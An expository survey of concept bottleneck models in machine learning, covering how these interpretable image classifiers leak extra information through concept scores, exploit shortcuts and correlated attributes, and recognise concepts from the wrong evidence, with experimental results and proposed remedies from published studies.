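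When the data fit several assignments of concept values equally well, the model's probabilities could at least reflect that uncertainty. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all of those values. If the model gave "pedestrian" a score of 50% at every red light, the engineers would see a reason not to reuse that concept. But many models treat their concepts as independent, which makes them commit to one option without evidence favoring it.

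### When the model also learns the rule

A concept bottleneck model normally learns its task head, which gives wrong concepts more ways to fit the task labels. If the extractor reads every 3 as a 7 and every 7 as a 3, the head can swap them back. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, counted the shortcuts in a small version of a task where the model tells whether the sum of two digits is odd. They found 64 with a fixed rule and about 100,000 when the model also learns the rule.

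They also prove when the training data identify the concepts. The theorem assumes that each input determines its true concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that blending concept values that lead to different answers can't make the head more confident. Under these assumptions, if no wrong combination of a fixed concept assignment and a rule fits the data, every model that fits the data as well as possible has learned the intended concepts and rule.

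Concepts still count as "intended" here if the model reorders them or exchanges their values one for one, as long as the head reverses the change. Concept B in the table of disc sizes would count. The theorem therefore guarantees D1 but not D2, and people still need some labels to find out which value means what.

The experiments fit the theory. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on sums without any concept labels reached an F1 score of 0.98 for the answers and 0.99 for the digits, after the researchers matched its concepts to the digits as well as possible. When the answer was only "odd" or "even", the scores were 0.90 and 0.09. Even a model with the correct rule built in scored 0.99 for the answers but only 0.43 for the digits. The odd-or-even task only requires a model to separate odd digits from even ones, and most of the models tested merged digits to some extent.

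Concept labels improved every measure in the odd-or-even task. Three other methods did not improve the quality of the concepts further, even when combined: rebuilding the input, spreading predictions evenly over the concept values, and learning from altered copies of the same picture. The last method did keep the model from merging digits. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues likewise consider preventing shortcuts without a lot of annotation an open problem.

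Full concept labels still don't determine what the head does with the concepts. In a final test, Bortolotti and colleagues left out all training pairs with an even digit first and an odd digit second, then tested the model on those pairs. In some runs they also trained the head directly on the true digits and their answers. The table gives F1 scores for the answers:

| Extra training | Familiar pairs | New pairs |
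|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Head trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept labels alone, the model did almost as well as the others on familiar pairs but failed on most of the new ones. The combination worked much better, but its head scored only 0.69 on average when the researchers gave it the true digits of the new pairs, and scores varied widely between runs. The head may have adapted to the extractor's particular scores, so that the full model was right more often than the rule it had learned.

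## How extra information enters correctly labelled concepts

Most concept bottleneck models pass the task head a score between 0 and 1 for each concept. The scores can agree with every yes/no label and still contain information unrelated to the concept. A task head that adapts to its extractor's scores, as the heads in the digit experiment may have done, can learn to use this information.

### Two messages in one score

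Take a concept c and an unrelated bit u, each of which is 1 half of the time, independently of the other. The answer to the task is u. Suppose that the extractor gives these scores:

| | u = 1 | u = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| c = 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Every score lies on the correct side of 0.5, so thresholding (counting scores above 0.5 as "present" and the rest as "absent") gives a concept accuracy of 100%. A head that receives only the true value of c can predict u with no more than 50% accuracy, but one that receives the score can reach 100% by outputting 1 for 0.9 and 0.3, and 0 for 0.7 and 0.1.

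More accurate scores don't necessarily stop the leak. If the extractor gives 0.99, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.01 instead, the usual concept loss (the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct value) falls from 0.23 to 0.02. But the four scores are still distinct, so u can be recovered exactly from them. The leak stops only when the score doesn't depend on u, and training on a loss that is already near zero does little to remove that dependence.

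With a single score, the head has to be flexible enough to follow the alternating pattern, because one cut-off would get u right at most 75% of the time. With two concepts, a weighted sum of their scores is enough. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true values can't separate them. But the extractor might give cats 0.98 for fur and 0.96 for tail, and give dogs the reverse. The head can then tell them apart by subtracting one score from the other.

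Joint training rewards this code because lowering one score from 0.98 to 0.96 adds only about 0.02 to the concept loss, while telling cats from dogs instead of guessing can reduce the answer loss by up to 0.69. The code also makes corrections harmful. If a person confirms that a dog has fur by setting that score to 1, the fur score now exceeds the tail score, and the head changes its answer from "dog" to "cat". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls extra information about the answer "task leakage" and extra information about another concept "inter-concept leakage".

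### Leakage without training on the task

Training the extractor first, on the concept labels alone, is not enough to keep extra information out. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using handwritten digits and two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, so both concepts were absent from every picture and their true values were useless for any task. They trained an extractor on these labels, froze it, and trained a second network to tell from the extractor's two scores whether the digit was odd or even. The second network reached 69% accuracy, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, since half the digits were odd.

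The extractor was not trained on the task. Its scores were useful because they reflect how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", and this distance varies even among inputs on the same side. The "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the pictures' positions along the direction in which they varied most, and the "is 5" score at −0.67. A picture's position along that direction is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy.

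Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, show the geometry with four clusters of points, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters. The answer is 1 for the clusters at −1 and 2, and 0 for the others, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the answer. An extractor that separates the upper clusters from the lower ones has to compute something like the height. Passing the four heights through the usual S-shaped function gives scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, almost exactly the pattern in the table above, but without any training on the answer. A simple head that predicted the answer from those of the three training points with the nearest scores was right 86% of the time with the scores and 50% with thresholded values.

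Leakage can also make a set of concepts look more relevant than it is. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the inputs had two features, and three mutually exclusive concepts divided them into groups. The true concept labels predicted the answer with 74.5% accuracy. The extractor identified the concepts with only 87% accuracy, yet a head trained on its output predicted the answer with 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. The head did better than the true labels because the extractor had passed on the two features in slightly distorted form. Someone who saw only the 95.9% and 99.3% figures could wrongly conclude that the three concepts explain nearly everything about the task. When the researchers squeezed the extractor's output into the range from 0 to 1, the distortion increased and accuracy fell to 89.5%, although the concepts and the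 task were the same.

### When a concept is missing

An extractor is more likely to leak when the labelled concepts leave out something the task needs. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers. Each number had one concept, which recorded whether it was positive. The answer was "yes" if at least two numbers were positive. They trained a joint model with labels and units for only two of the three concepts.

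The two labelled concepts agree half of the time, and when they do, they determine the answer. Otherwise the answer depends entirely on the third concept, and the model has to guess. The best possible result from two true labels is therefore an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.875, which a network trained on those labels achieved exactly. (The paper mistakenly puts the highest possible accuracy at about 83%.) The joint model's AUROC was 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a score that represented only its own concept would give 0.5.

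Labelling all three concepts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Each concept's score still predicted the other two concepts with an AUROC above 0.6, even though the three were independent in the data. This also distorts explanations, because the learned head gave the first concept more importance than it has in the true rule.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, a 2020 method that aligns chosen directions in a layer with concepts and removes the correlations between directions. The task was to recognise digits below 4, with the concepts "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". The researchers assigned directions only to the first two. After training, the directions passed the method's own tests of purity, yet the researchers could predict any of the three concepts from any of the directions.

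One reason is that the purity tests use a single summary number for each concept, while the head receives a richer representation. The other is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. In the first example, suppose the extractor swaps the two lower scores, so that 0.1 goes with u = 1 and 0.3 with u = 0. The average score is now 0.5 for both values of u, so the score and u are uncorrelated. But the score still determines u, which is 1 when the score is far from 0.5 and 0 when it is closer.

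### Doubt that helps with the answer

In that version of the example, u determines how confident the extractor appears. Real confidence can be informative in the same way, but it is less clear whether that counts as leakage. If bone spurs are hard to see mainly in blurred x-rays, and one hospital produces most of the blurred x-rays, a score of 0.6 reflects real doubt about the spur but is also evidence of where the patient was treated.

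Lockhart and colleagues want to keep honest doubt and remove the rest. They made a second set of points in which, whenever the answer is 0, the concept is impossible to determine. A head that knows when the extractor is unsure can therefore do very well, and thresholding destroys exactly that information. Their method uses dropout, which switches off random units of a network during training. They leave it on at prediction time, run the extractor many times, threshold each result, and pass on the share of runs that voted "present". The table gives the accuracy of the answers:

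| Data | Soft scores | Thresholded | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept irrelevant to the answer | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Doubt reveals the answer | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Odd or even, with two digits missing | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The method removed the leak in the first and third rows and kept most of the useful uncertainty in the second. Averaging the scores over the runs without first thresholding each one brought the leak back.

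The result probably depends on how far the data lie from the boundary. A share of votes is still a number between 0 and 1, and points near the boundary will change sides in more of the runs. In the first row, the clusters were far enough from the boundary that nearly all runs agreed. If they had been closer, the share of votes could have reflected distance, as an ordinary score does. The method also assumes that doubt about a concept is a legitimate basis for an answer, and a user who reads "bone spur: 60%" as a statement about bone may disagree.

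### Why meaningless concepts work

A concept score that reflects the input's distance from a boundary is one measurement of the input. With enough of these measurements, a head can reconstruct the input, whatever concepts the boundaries represent.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested this by replacing human concepts with random ones. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each picture of a 0, 1, 6 or 7 by which side of each boundary it fell on. They then trained a sequential model to predict these labels, and its head to tell odd digits from even ones. Accuracy rose with the number of random concepts and approached the 99% achieved by a network that used the pixels directly.

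A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers, a and b, and classifies it by the sign of a − b. Two random "concepts" measure

s₁ = a + 2b

s₂ = 3a + b

Neither s₁ nor s₂ means anything by itself, but (3s₂ − 4s₁) / 5 = a − b. A head with a weight of 0.6 on s₂ and −0.8 on s₁ therefore gives exactly the same answers as the original network. In general, if a representation contains n numbers, n random measurements will almost certainly determine it completely.

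Fewer random concepts are enough if the representations occupy only part of the available space. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues prove in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) that if the representations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random concepts allow a head to reconstruct them exactly and reproduce the original classifier. This still holds if the scores are squeezed reversibly into a fixed range. A real network's representations don't lie in a perfectly flat subspace, but random projections also tend to preserve the distances between points on a curved surface of low dimension. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found that bottlenecks built from real concept vocabularies did only slightly better than random ones of the same size.

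Many recent bottleneck models are especially open to this problem because they are linear throughout. They compute the concept scores as a weighted sum of a frozen network's activations f(x), and the answer as a weighted sum of the scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one:

W₂(W₁ f(x)) = (W₂W₁) f(x)

Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts of such a model with random strings of letters and with vocabulary from an article on Roman law. The model still classified photographs from 100 classes with more than 85% accuracy. They then added a non-linear step inside the concept extractor, so that the two sums no longer collapse into one, and using random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. The non-linear step makes the model depend more on its choice of concepts, but it does not prevent leakage in general, because the extractors in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments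 were non-linear and still leaked. Tapli and colleagues call for further checks on whether their models leak.

In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) try to limit the number of measurements that any one decision can use. They show that classes with linearly separable representations very probably remain linearly separable after projection onto random concepts, once the number of concepts is on the order of the representation's dimension. In practice, fewer concepts were enough. With 512-dimensional representations from CLIP, a model that maps images and text into the same space, 64 random dictionary phrases gave 90% accuracy on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

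Their remedy is a tree of small bottlenecks. The first one might separate animals from vehicles and a later one cats from dogs, each with its own short list of concepts. For random concepts to work at every branching point, each point needs a full set of its own. The table compares the tree with ordinary "flat" bottlenecks that have the same total number of concepts (60 for CIFAR-10 and 400 for the other two):

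| Collection | Flat, random | Flat, meaningful | Tree, random | Tree, meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89% | 91% | 76% | 92% |
| Birds | 52% | 65% | 47% | 66% |
| TinyImageNet | 69% | 70% | 65% | 71% |

In a flat bottleneck, meaningful concepts gave accuracy only one or two points higher than random ones on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The tree widened this gap without losing accuracy and prevented some absurd explanations. For one picture of a cat, the flat model's leading concepts included "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the tree uses only for vehicles. But most of the leak remains on TinyImageNet, where the tree still reaches 65% accuracy with random phrases, compared with the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 classes.

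### Training the head on true labels

The remedies below act on the head, its input, or the scores themselves. The simplest is the independent scheme, which trains the head on the concept labels instead of the scores. In the first example, those labels are only c = 0 and c = 1, which are unrelated to u, so the head would do no better than chance. The scores would still contain u, but the head would not have learned how they encode it.

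Havasi and colleagues compared this scheme with others on the bird photographs and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict an early-warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". In both tasks, the concepts contain all the information needed to predict the answer. They used an unusually strict measure of concept accuracy, in which an example is correct only if every concept is right.

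| Model | Hospital: concepts | Hospital: answer | Birds: concepts | Birds: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

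The independently trained model was two percentage points less accurate than the best joint model on the hospital answers and ten points less accurate on the birds. But it improved as the researchers replaced more of its predicted concepts with true ones. The sequential and joint models got worse, and they still gave wrong answers when every concept was correct.

The model in the fourth row classifies 82% of the birds correctly but gets all 112 concepts right for only 0.1% of them. That 0.1% makes its concept predictions look worse than they are, because even a model that was right on each concept 97% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 112 right for only about 3% of birds.

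### Passing on only yes or no

A hard model gives the head only yes/no concept values. Havasi and colleagues' version uses the extractor's probabilities to sample 200 complete sets of concept values for each input. The head, trained on true labels, makes a prediction for each set, and the model averages the predictions. Uncertainty about a concept therefore still affects the result, but only through the head's predictions with the concept present or absent.

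Drawing each concept separately creates a new problem, because it can produce impossible combinations. Suppose an animal has either fur or scales, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.5. Separate draws give the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. A soft head can learn that this pair of scores means "one or the other", but a head trained only on real combinations has no sound basis for a prediction when it receives both or neither. The autoregressive model draws the concepts in sequence and makes each probability depend on the values already drawn. Once it has drawn "fur", the probability of "scales" drops to nearly zero.

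This made hard models perform about as well as soft ones. The autoregressive model had the best answers on the hospital data and came within a point of the best joint model on birds. Corrections improved its answers on both. However, it takes more computing time. One pass through the hospital data took 173 seconds instead of about 25, and the bird model needed 200 passes of 83 seconds, compared with 60 passes of 53 seconds for the soft models. Corrections are also more complicated, since a corrected value has to influence concepts earlier in the sequence.

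Havasi and colleagues attribute the soft models' lower concept accuracy to leakage, but the bird results don't support this well. The extractors of the independent soft model and the plain hard model minimise the same loss, and their concept accuracy is the same on the hospital data. Leakage therefore can't explain the 20-point difference between them on birds, which is probably due to the hard model training for 150 passes and the soft one for 60. Reducing λ in the joint models lowered concept accuracy on both datasets, which is clearer evidence of leakage, as is the effect of corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) similarly reports that supplying all the true concept values made hard models more accurate but sharply reduced the accuracy of a model whose head reads continuous scores.

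### Why a yes or no can still say too much

Replacing a concept's score with a yes or no greatly reduces how much information it can carry, since a score can distinguish any number of cases and a yes or no only two. If the yes or no always matches the concept's true value, it can't leak, because it contains no information beyond that value.

Real extractors make mistakes, though, and the pattern of mistakes can carry information about the class. There are 227,920 ways to get exactly three of 112 concepts wrong, more than enough to give each of 200 bird species its own combination. If an extractor always makes the same three mistakes for one species, a head trained on its thresholded output can learn to recognise that species by them, while average concept accuracy stays above 97%. The mistakes only have to be regular, as they will be if some species are usually photographed against the sky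 or with their wings closed. Training the head on true concept labels prevents it from learning these regularities, so thresholding works best when combined with independent training.

The number of concepts also matters. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with random boundaries, the yes/no values also predicted odd or even increasingly well as the researchers added concepts, though always less well than the scores. Each bit splits the space of pictures at an arbitrary place, and many bits together narrow down where a picture lies. This is not strictly leakage, because the head used only the true values of the random concepts, but it undermines the explanation in much the same way. A long list of correct yes/no concepts can support accurate answers even if none of them is meaningfully connected to the task.

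Using hard values also shows how much of a soft model's accuracy came from leakage, as it did on PartImageNet. Whether to accept the lower accuracy or supply the missing information another way depends on how complete the concept set is.

### Fixing the rule in advance

A leak is useful only to a head that can learn to read it. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore replace the learned head with a fixed table that lists which concepts belong to which class. A class's score is the sum of the scores of its concepts:

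score of class j = Σᵢ cᵢ × Iᵢⱼ

Here cᵢ is the score of concept i, and Iᵢⱼ is 1 if the table assigns concept i to class j and 0 otherwise. Suppose the table lists fur, tail and whiskers for "cat", and fur, tail and floppy ears for "dog". Fur and tail add the same amount to both sums, so slight differences in their scores can no longer separate the two animals. The decision depends only on whether whiskers score higher than floppy ears. Two classes with identical lists would always have equal sums.

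The model, SupCBM, was as accurate as an ordinary classifier on the same frozen network for both CIFAR collections (89% and 70%), and within a percentage point of it on birds and skin lesions. Sun and colleagues then removed the most important concepts step by step, reasoning that a model that depends on its concepts should fail quickly. SupCBM's accuracy fell faster than LaBo's, the best of the earlier models they had compared. A model with random "concepts" still had about 90% accuracy on a collection of flowers after losing the most important tenth of its concepts.

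The researchers conclude that their design eliminates leakage, but their argument covers only the concepts that two classes share. The extractor can still recognise a cat by its outline and raise the score for "whiskers" accordingly. Training even encourages this, because the loss for the answer also adjusts the extractor. The labels encourage it too. GPT-4, a language model, wrote a list of visible features for each class, and each training picture received labels only from its own class's list. If "short fur" appears only on the list for dogs, no cat will ever have that label, however short its fur. An extractor that matches such labels has to identify the class. The removal test can't detect this, since accuracy would fall just as quickly if the "whiskers" score simply indicated "cat". If information about the class still gets through, one would also expect the model to nearly match an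 unrestricted classifier, as it does.

### Penalising everything except the concept

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) attribute the extra information to the concept loss, which rewards a score for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing more. In the extreme case, one internal value could encode the whole picture and still achieve a low concept loss.

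Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds the missing penalty. The model computes an internal value z for each concept and then converts z to a probability. The penalty is proportional to the squared distance between z and a target that depends only on the label. For a yes/no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to z before passing it on. In the first example, the scores 0.9 and 0.7 correspond to z values of about 2.2 and 0.8. Both have the target 3, so the penalty pulls them together, and the noise makes any remaining gap harder to detect. A setting γ controls the weight of the penalty relative to the accuracy of the answers.

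To measure what was left, the researchers chose properties that had no labels, such as the colour of a wall. They trained one classifier to predict each property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the internal values together. The leak is the share of the uncertainty about the property that the internal values removed. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the strongest penalty they tried:

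| Collection | Leak, ordinary | Leak, penalised | Answer, ordinary | Answer, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm holding an object | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Coloured 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows are a full-scale version of the example with c and u. The task was to name an object's shape, and the labels described only other properties, such as its colour or size. Hard autoregressive models, whose heads receive only those properties, were right 24% and 30% of the time, while the ordinary bottleneck was right almost every time. All the models identified every labelled concept with 100% accuracy, so concept accuracy did not reveal that the ordinary bottleneck's scores also contained the shape.

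With the strongest penalty, accuracy on these two tasks dropped to the level of the hard models. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this loss is not a defect, because the extra accuracy came from information outside the concepts. This is right if the model is meant to explain its answers by those concepts, but a user who needs accurate answers would have to find better concepts first.

The penalty was much less effective on photographs. Almost all of the measured leak on CIFAR-10 remained, and the researchers acknowledge that removing it completely is still difficult when pictures vary a lot. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on birds. Weak and medium penalties also made corrections more effective than in the other models on CIFAR-10 and birds, particularly when some concepts were left uncorrected.

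Choosing γ is harder than the table makes it look. With the weakest penalty, the measured leak on the coloured shapes fell from 18.1% to 2.5%, but the model still correctly identified 100% of the shapes, more than three times as many as the labelled concepts allow. The measure covered the colours of the floor and wall but not the shape, so it missed the leak that mattered most for the answer.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also adds a leakage term to the training loss of models that handle both pictures and text. It combines this term with a more flexible head and reports a better balance of task accuracy, concept detection and leakage than earlier methods. Such penalties compare a concept's value with its label, so they do not affect which part of the picture the extractor uses to compute that value.

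## When a concept is recognised from the wrong evidence

A label such as "black legs" gives the value an extractor should output for a photograph, but it doesn't show where the legs are. If nearly every bird with black legs also has a black body, the extractor can match the label by using the body's colour. The remedies for leakage don't address this, because the yes/no value is correct and need not contain extra information.

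### Why the bird labels reward recognising the species

The standard bird dataset makes this shortcut unusually easy. Each original label came from a single crowdworker with no bird expertise, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues removed these differences by taking a majority vote within each species, so the species now determines all 112 labels. An extractor that recognises the species can get every concept right using a table of 200 rows, one per species.

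A concept extractor that identifies the species and then outputs that species' attributes would score well even when it got the species wrong, because similar species share most of their attributes. Suppose it names the wrong species for 24% of birds, and the wrong species differs from the right one in 16 of the 112 attributes. Its concept error would be 0.24 × 16/112, or about 0.034. The independent model of Koh and colleagues had the same concept error and a species error of 24%. The 16 is an assumption, so the match doesn't prove that their model worked this way, but the model's concept accuracy doesn't rule that out.

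The extractor can match some labels only by using the wrong evidence. The dataset records which parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues didn't use this information in training. A swimming duck with its legs under water still has a label for leg colour, and the extractor has to infer the colour from the rest of the bird to match it. The vote also gives young birds the colours of adults, and males and females the same colours.

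Correlated attributes allow shortcuts even without the vote. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, estimate how accurate a detector can be if it uses only other concepts as clues. Suppose there are s clues, each is available in at least a share β of the pictures, and an available clue gives the right value at least 1 − α of the time. They put the detector's error at no more than:

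α + (1 − β)^s

With six clues, each available half the time and right 98% of the time, this gives 0.02 + 0.016, or about 3.6%. The second term is the chance that no clue is available, and it shrinks this quickly only if the clues occur independently. Bird attributes often occur together, so each extra clue would help less.

### Where the saliency maps point

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) used saliency maps to trace concept scores back to pixels. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the three saliency methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Joint and independent models gave similar results. An independent model's extractor learns only from concept labels, so training on the final task can't explain the misplaced evidence.

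The saliency maps may be unreliable. Margeloiu and colleagues show only a few example photographs, and they suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks. If so, a map could miss the leg even when the model used it.

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the problem across a whole dataset. For each concept in each photograph, they drew a box of fixed size around the peak of the saliency map and checked whether the annotated body part lay inside it. Their concept trustworthiness score is the share of boxes that contained the part. The original bottleneck design scored between 12% and 26% with eight image networks. Three later designs scored between 10% and 46%.

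These scores still depend on saliency maps, but one example doesn't. A model gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and when the researchers removed the bird's head from the picture, the probability fell only to 82.7%.

### Hiding the part and watching the score

In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited a bird's bill out of a photograph, and the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these three concepts, its confidence remained high even after they removed the whole head.

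Raman and colleagues ran this test on a larger scale. They blacked out the part that a concept refers to and measured the change in the concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. They then hid parts that belong to other concepts and measured the change in the same score.

| Pictures | Concept's own part hidden | Another part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
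| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On birds, the scores changed little, and by almost the same amount, whichever part was hidden. In one photograph, the model still predicted the tail colour with the tail masked. Most bird attributes are absent from most birds, so many scores start near 0 and have little room to fall. This may explain why the changes are small, but not why they are almost equal. Masks in an average colour gave similar results to black ones.

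Raman and colleagues' bird results don't support their recommendation to use newer designs that represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score. The scores of two such designs changed less, but no more selectively. They changed by 0.035 and 0.034 in one design, and by 0.008 and 0.007 in the other.

They also searched for the most damaging change they could make outside a concept's own region. The artificial pictures contained squares and triangles whose shapes were independent of each other, so the models had no correlations to exploit, and they identified every shape correctly. Even so, the search changed concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Masking another shape changed the scores of a seven-layer network by only 0.052. The search therefore shows how easily someone could manipulate these models more than it shows what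 evidence they use on ordinary pictures.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025, revised 2026) gives an example in which hiding parts of a hummingbird raised the scores of several concepts that describe those parts. Two of the four concept predictions shown became wrong, but the model still named the species correctly. This is only one picture, but it shows that a correct answer does not guarantee that the concepts behind it are correct.

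### When two concepts nearly always appear together

A test that needs no photo editing compares concept accuracy on photographs where two concepts are both present or both absent with accuracy on photographs where only one is present. Heidemann and colleagues found that for strongly correlated bird attributes, such as a yellow belly and a yellow breast, accuracy was lower when only one was present. However, photographs with only one of the two concepts may be rare or missing. In a collection of traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts had enough examples to compare.

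One of those pairs was the digits 1 and 2, which often appear on the same sign. Removing the 2 from a picture changed the scores for both digits, while removing the 1 changed neither score much. Yet the model had seemed to have more trouble with the 2 in the comparison of accuracies. So the two tests can give different results about which concept a model has failed to learn, perhaps because the model also uses other features of the sign.

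The researchers then controlled the correlation by generating pictures of two to four solid shapes and varying how often a ring and a many-sided ball appeared together. They tested the models on pictures in which the shapes were independent. Accuracy for the ring stayed high, while accuracy for the ball dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, or earlier if there was less training data. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy was 99.5% for the ring and 43.1% for the ball. The models had learned the easier shape and used it as a sign of the harder one. For a model trained with a correlation of 0.89, a test set with the same correlation did not reveal the problem.

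The correlation also reduced accuracy for other concepts. When cubes always appeared with rings, accuracy fell to 44% for cubes and to 77% for cylinders, which were not correlated with anything. Training a separate network for each concept restored accuracy for cylinders to about 98%, but did not improve it for cubes. The researchers suggest that cubes and cylinders normally share visual features, which a shared network doesn't learn if it can avoid learning to recognise cubes.

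### Varied combinations change what a model looks at

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, give the best evidence that the training data, rather than the bottleneck design, causes much of this. Each of their images shows three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the task is to name the poker hand. In one version of the dataset, they drew the cards at random from the full pack. In another, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards. In both versions, every label was correct and every labelled card was visible.

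With random cards, 70–80% of the positive relevance in most concepts' saliency maps fell on the right card. With fixed hands, the maps mostly failed to single out the right card. For example, the two of hearts and the four of hearts appeared only in the straight flush, so a detector for one could use the other without error. The four of clubs appeared in two hands, with different other cards in each, and its map did highlight the right card. Concept accuracy was marginally higher for the models that used the wrong evidence, at 99.99% with fixed hands compared with 99.93% with random cards.

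This experiment also relies on saliency maps, but the maps found the right card when the data allowed it, so they are not useless. However, cards are much easier to tell apart than the parts of a bird, and the features of real birds don't occur in random combinations.

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests new combinations of species and attributes with 38,400 synthetic pictures of birds. The pictures show 33 species, each with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. An image generator asked for such a bird tends to draw an ordinary blue jay, so the researchers generated two pictures together, one of the blue jay and one of any bird with a yellow crown. They kept the two similar in the early steps so that the crown carried over to the blue jay. Another model and human reviewers then checked the results.

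A bottleneck model shown the blue jay with the yellow crown predicted a blue crown, along with every other attribute listed for blue jays. Bader and colleagues found that models trained on the original labels for each photograph also failed to detect the new attributes reliably, so majority voting does not fully explain the error. Because real blue jays all have blue crowns, even perfect labels for each photograph would leave crown colour correlated with species.

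### What the remedies cost

The remedies differ greatly in how much work they require. For a collection the size of the bird dataset, people would have to supply roughly the following:

| Remedy | Human work |
|---|---|
| Labels by species (the usual practice) | 22,400 table entries |
| Labels for each photograph | 1.3 million yes/no judgements |
| Location of each body part | up to 177,000 marked points |
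| Pictures with recombined attributes | checks on samples of generated pictures |
| Sorting concepts by body part | one list of 112 concepts |
| Grouping the network's filters | none |

Labels for each photograph can separate a concept from the concepts that usually appear with it only if some photographs show one without the other. Heidemann and colleagues gave such photographs extra weight in the training loss. With a correlation of 0.88 between the ring and the ball, this raised accuracy for the ball from 93.4% to 97.0%, and with a correlation of 0.94, from 71.9% to 80.6%. The method needs no new labels, but each of these tests had just one correlated pair, while the bird data have more than a hundred pairs with correlations above 0.6.

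Region masks address the problem directly, because training can penalise a concept score that depends on pixels outside the mask. Outlining a part takes much longer than answering yes or no, and Heidemann and colleagues suggest marking the location in only a few examples. Some concepts, such as the size of a bird, have no region of their own. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained concept directions with masks and found mixed effects.

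Huang, Song and colleagues try to make a model predict concepts from the right parts of a picture without marked locations. They suspect that the errors start when a network averages its features over the whole picture before predicting the concepts, which mixes features of the legs with features of the wings. Their model instead compares every position with 2,000 learned patterns, each meant to represent a part, and predicts the concepts from the best matches. Some training losses keep positions inside the network aligned with positions in the picture. Another loss draws together the regions used for concepts of the same body part and pushes apart the regions used for different parts. It requires only a list of which concept belongs to which part.

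With one network, this raised the trustworthiness score from 21% to 71% and species accuracy from 79% to 81%. Across all eight networks, the new scores ranged from 42% to 71%. The comparison with older models is somewhat uneven, because their maps came from a general saliency method and the new model's maps came from its pattern matches. In a separate, more convincing test, blanking out the relevant part reduced concept accuracy more than it did in a version of the model without the extra losses, as it should if the concept depends on that part.

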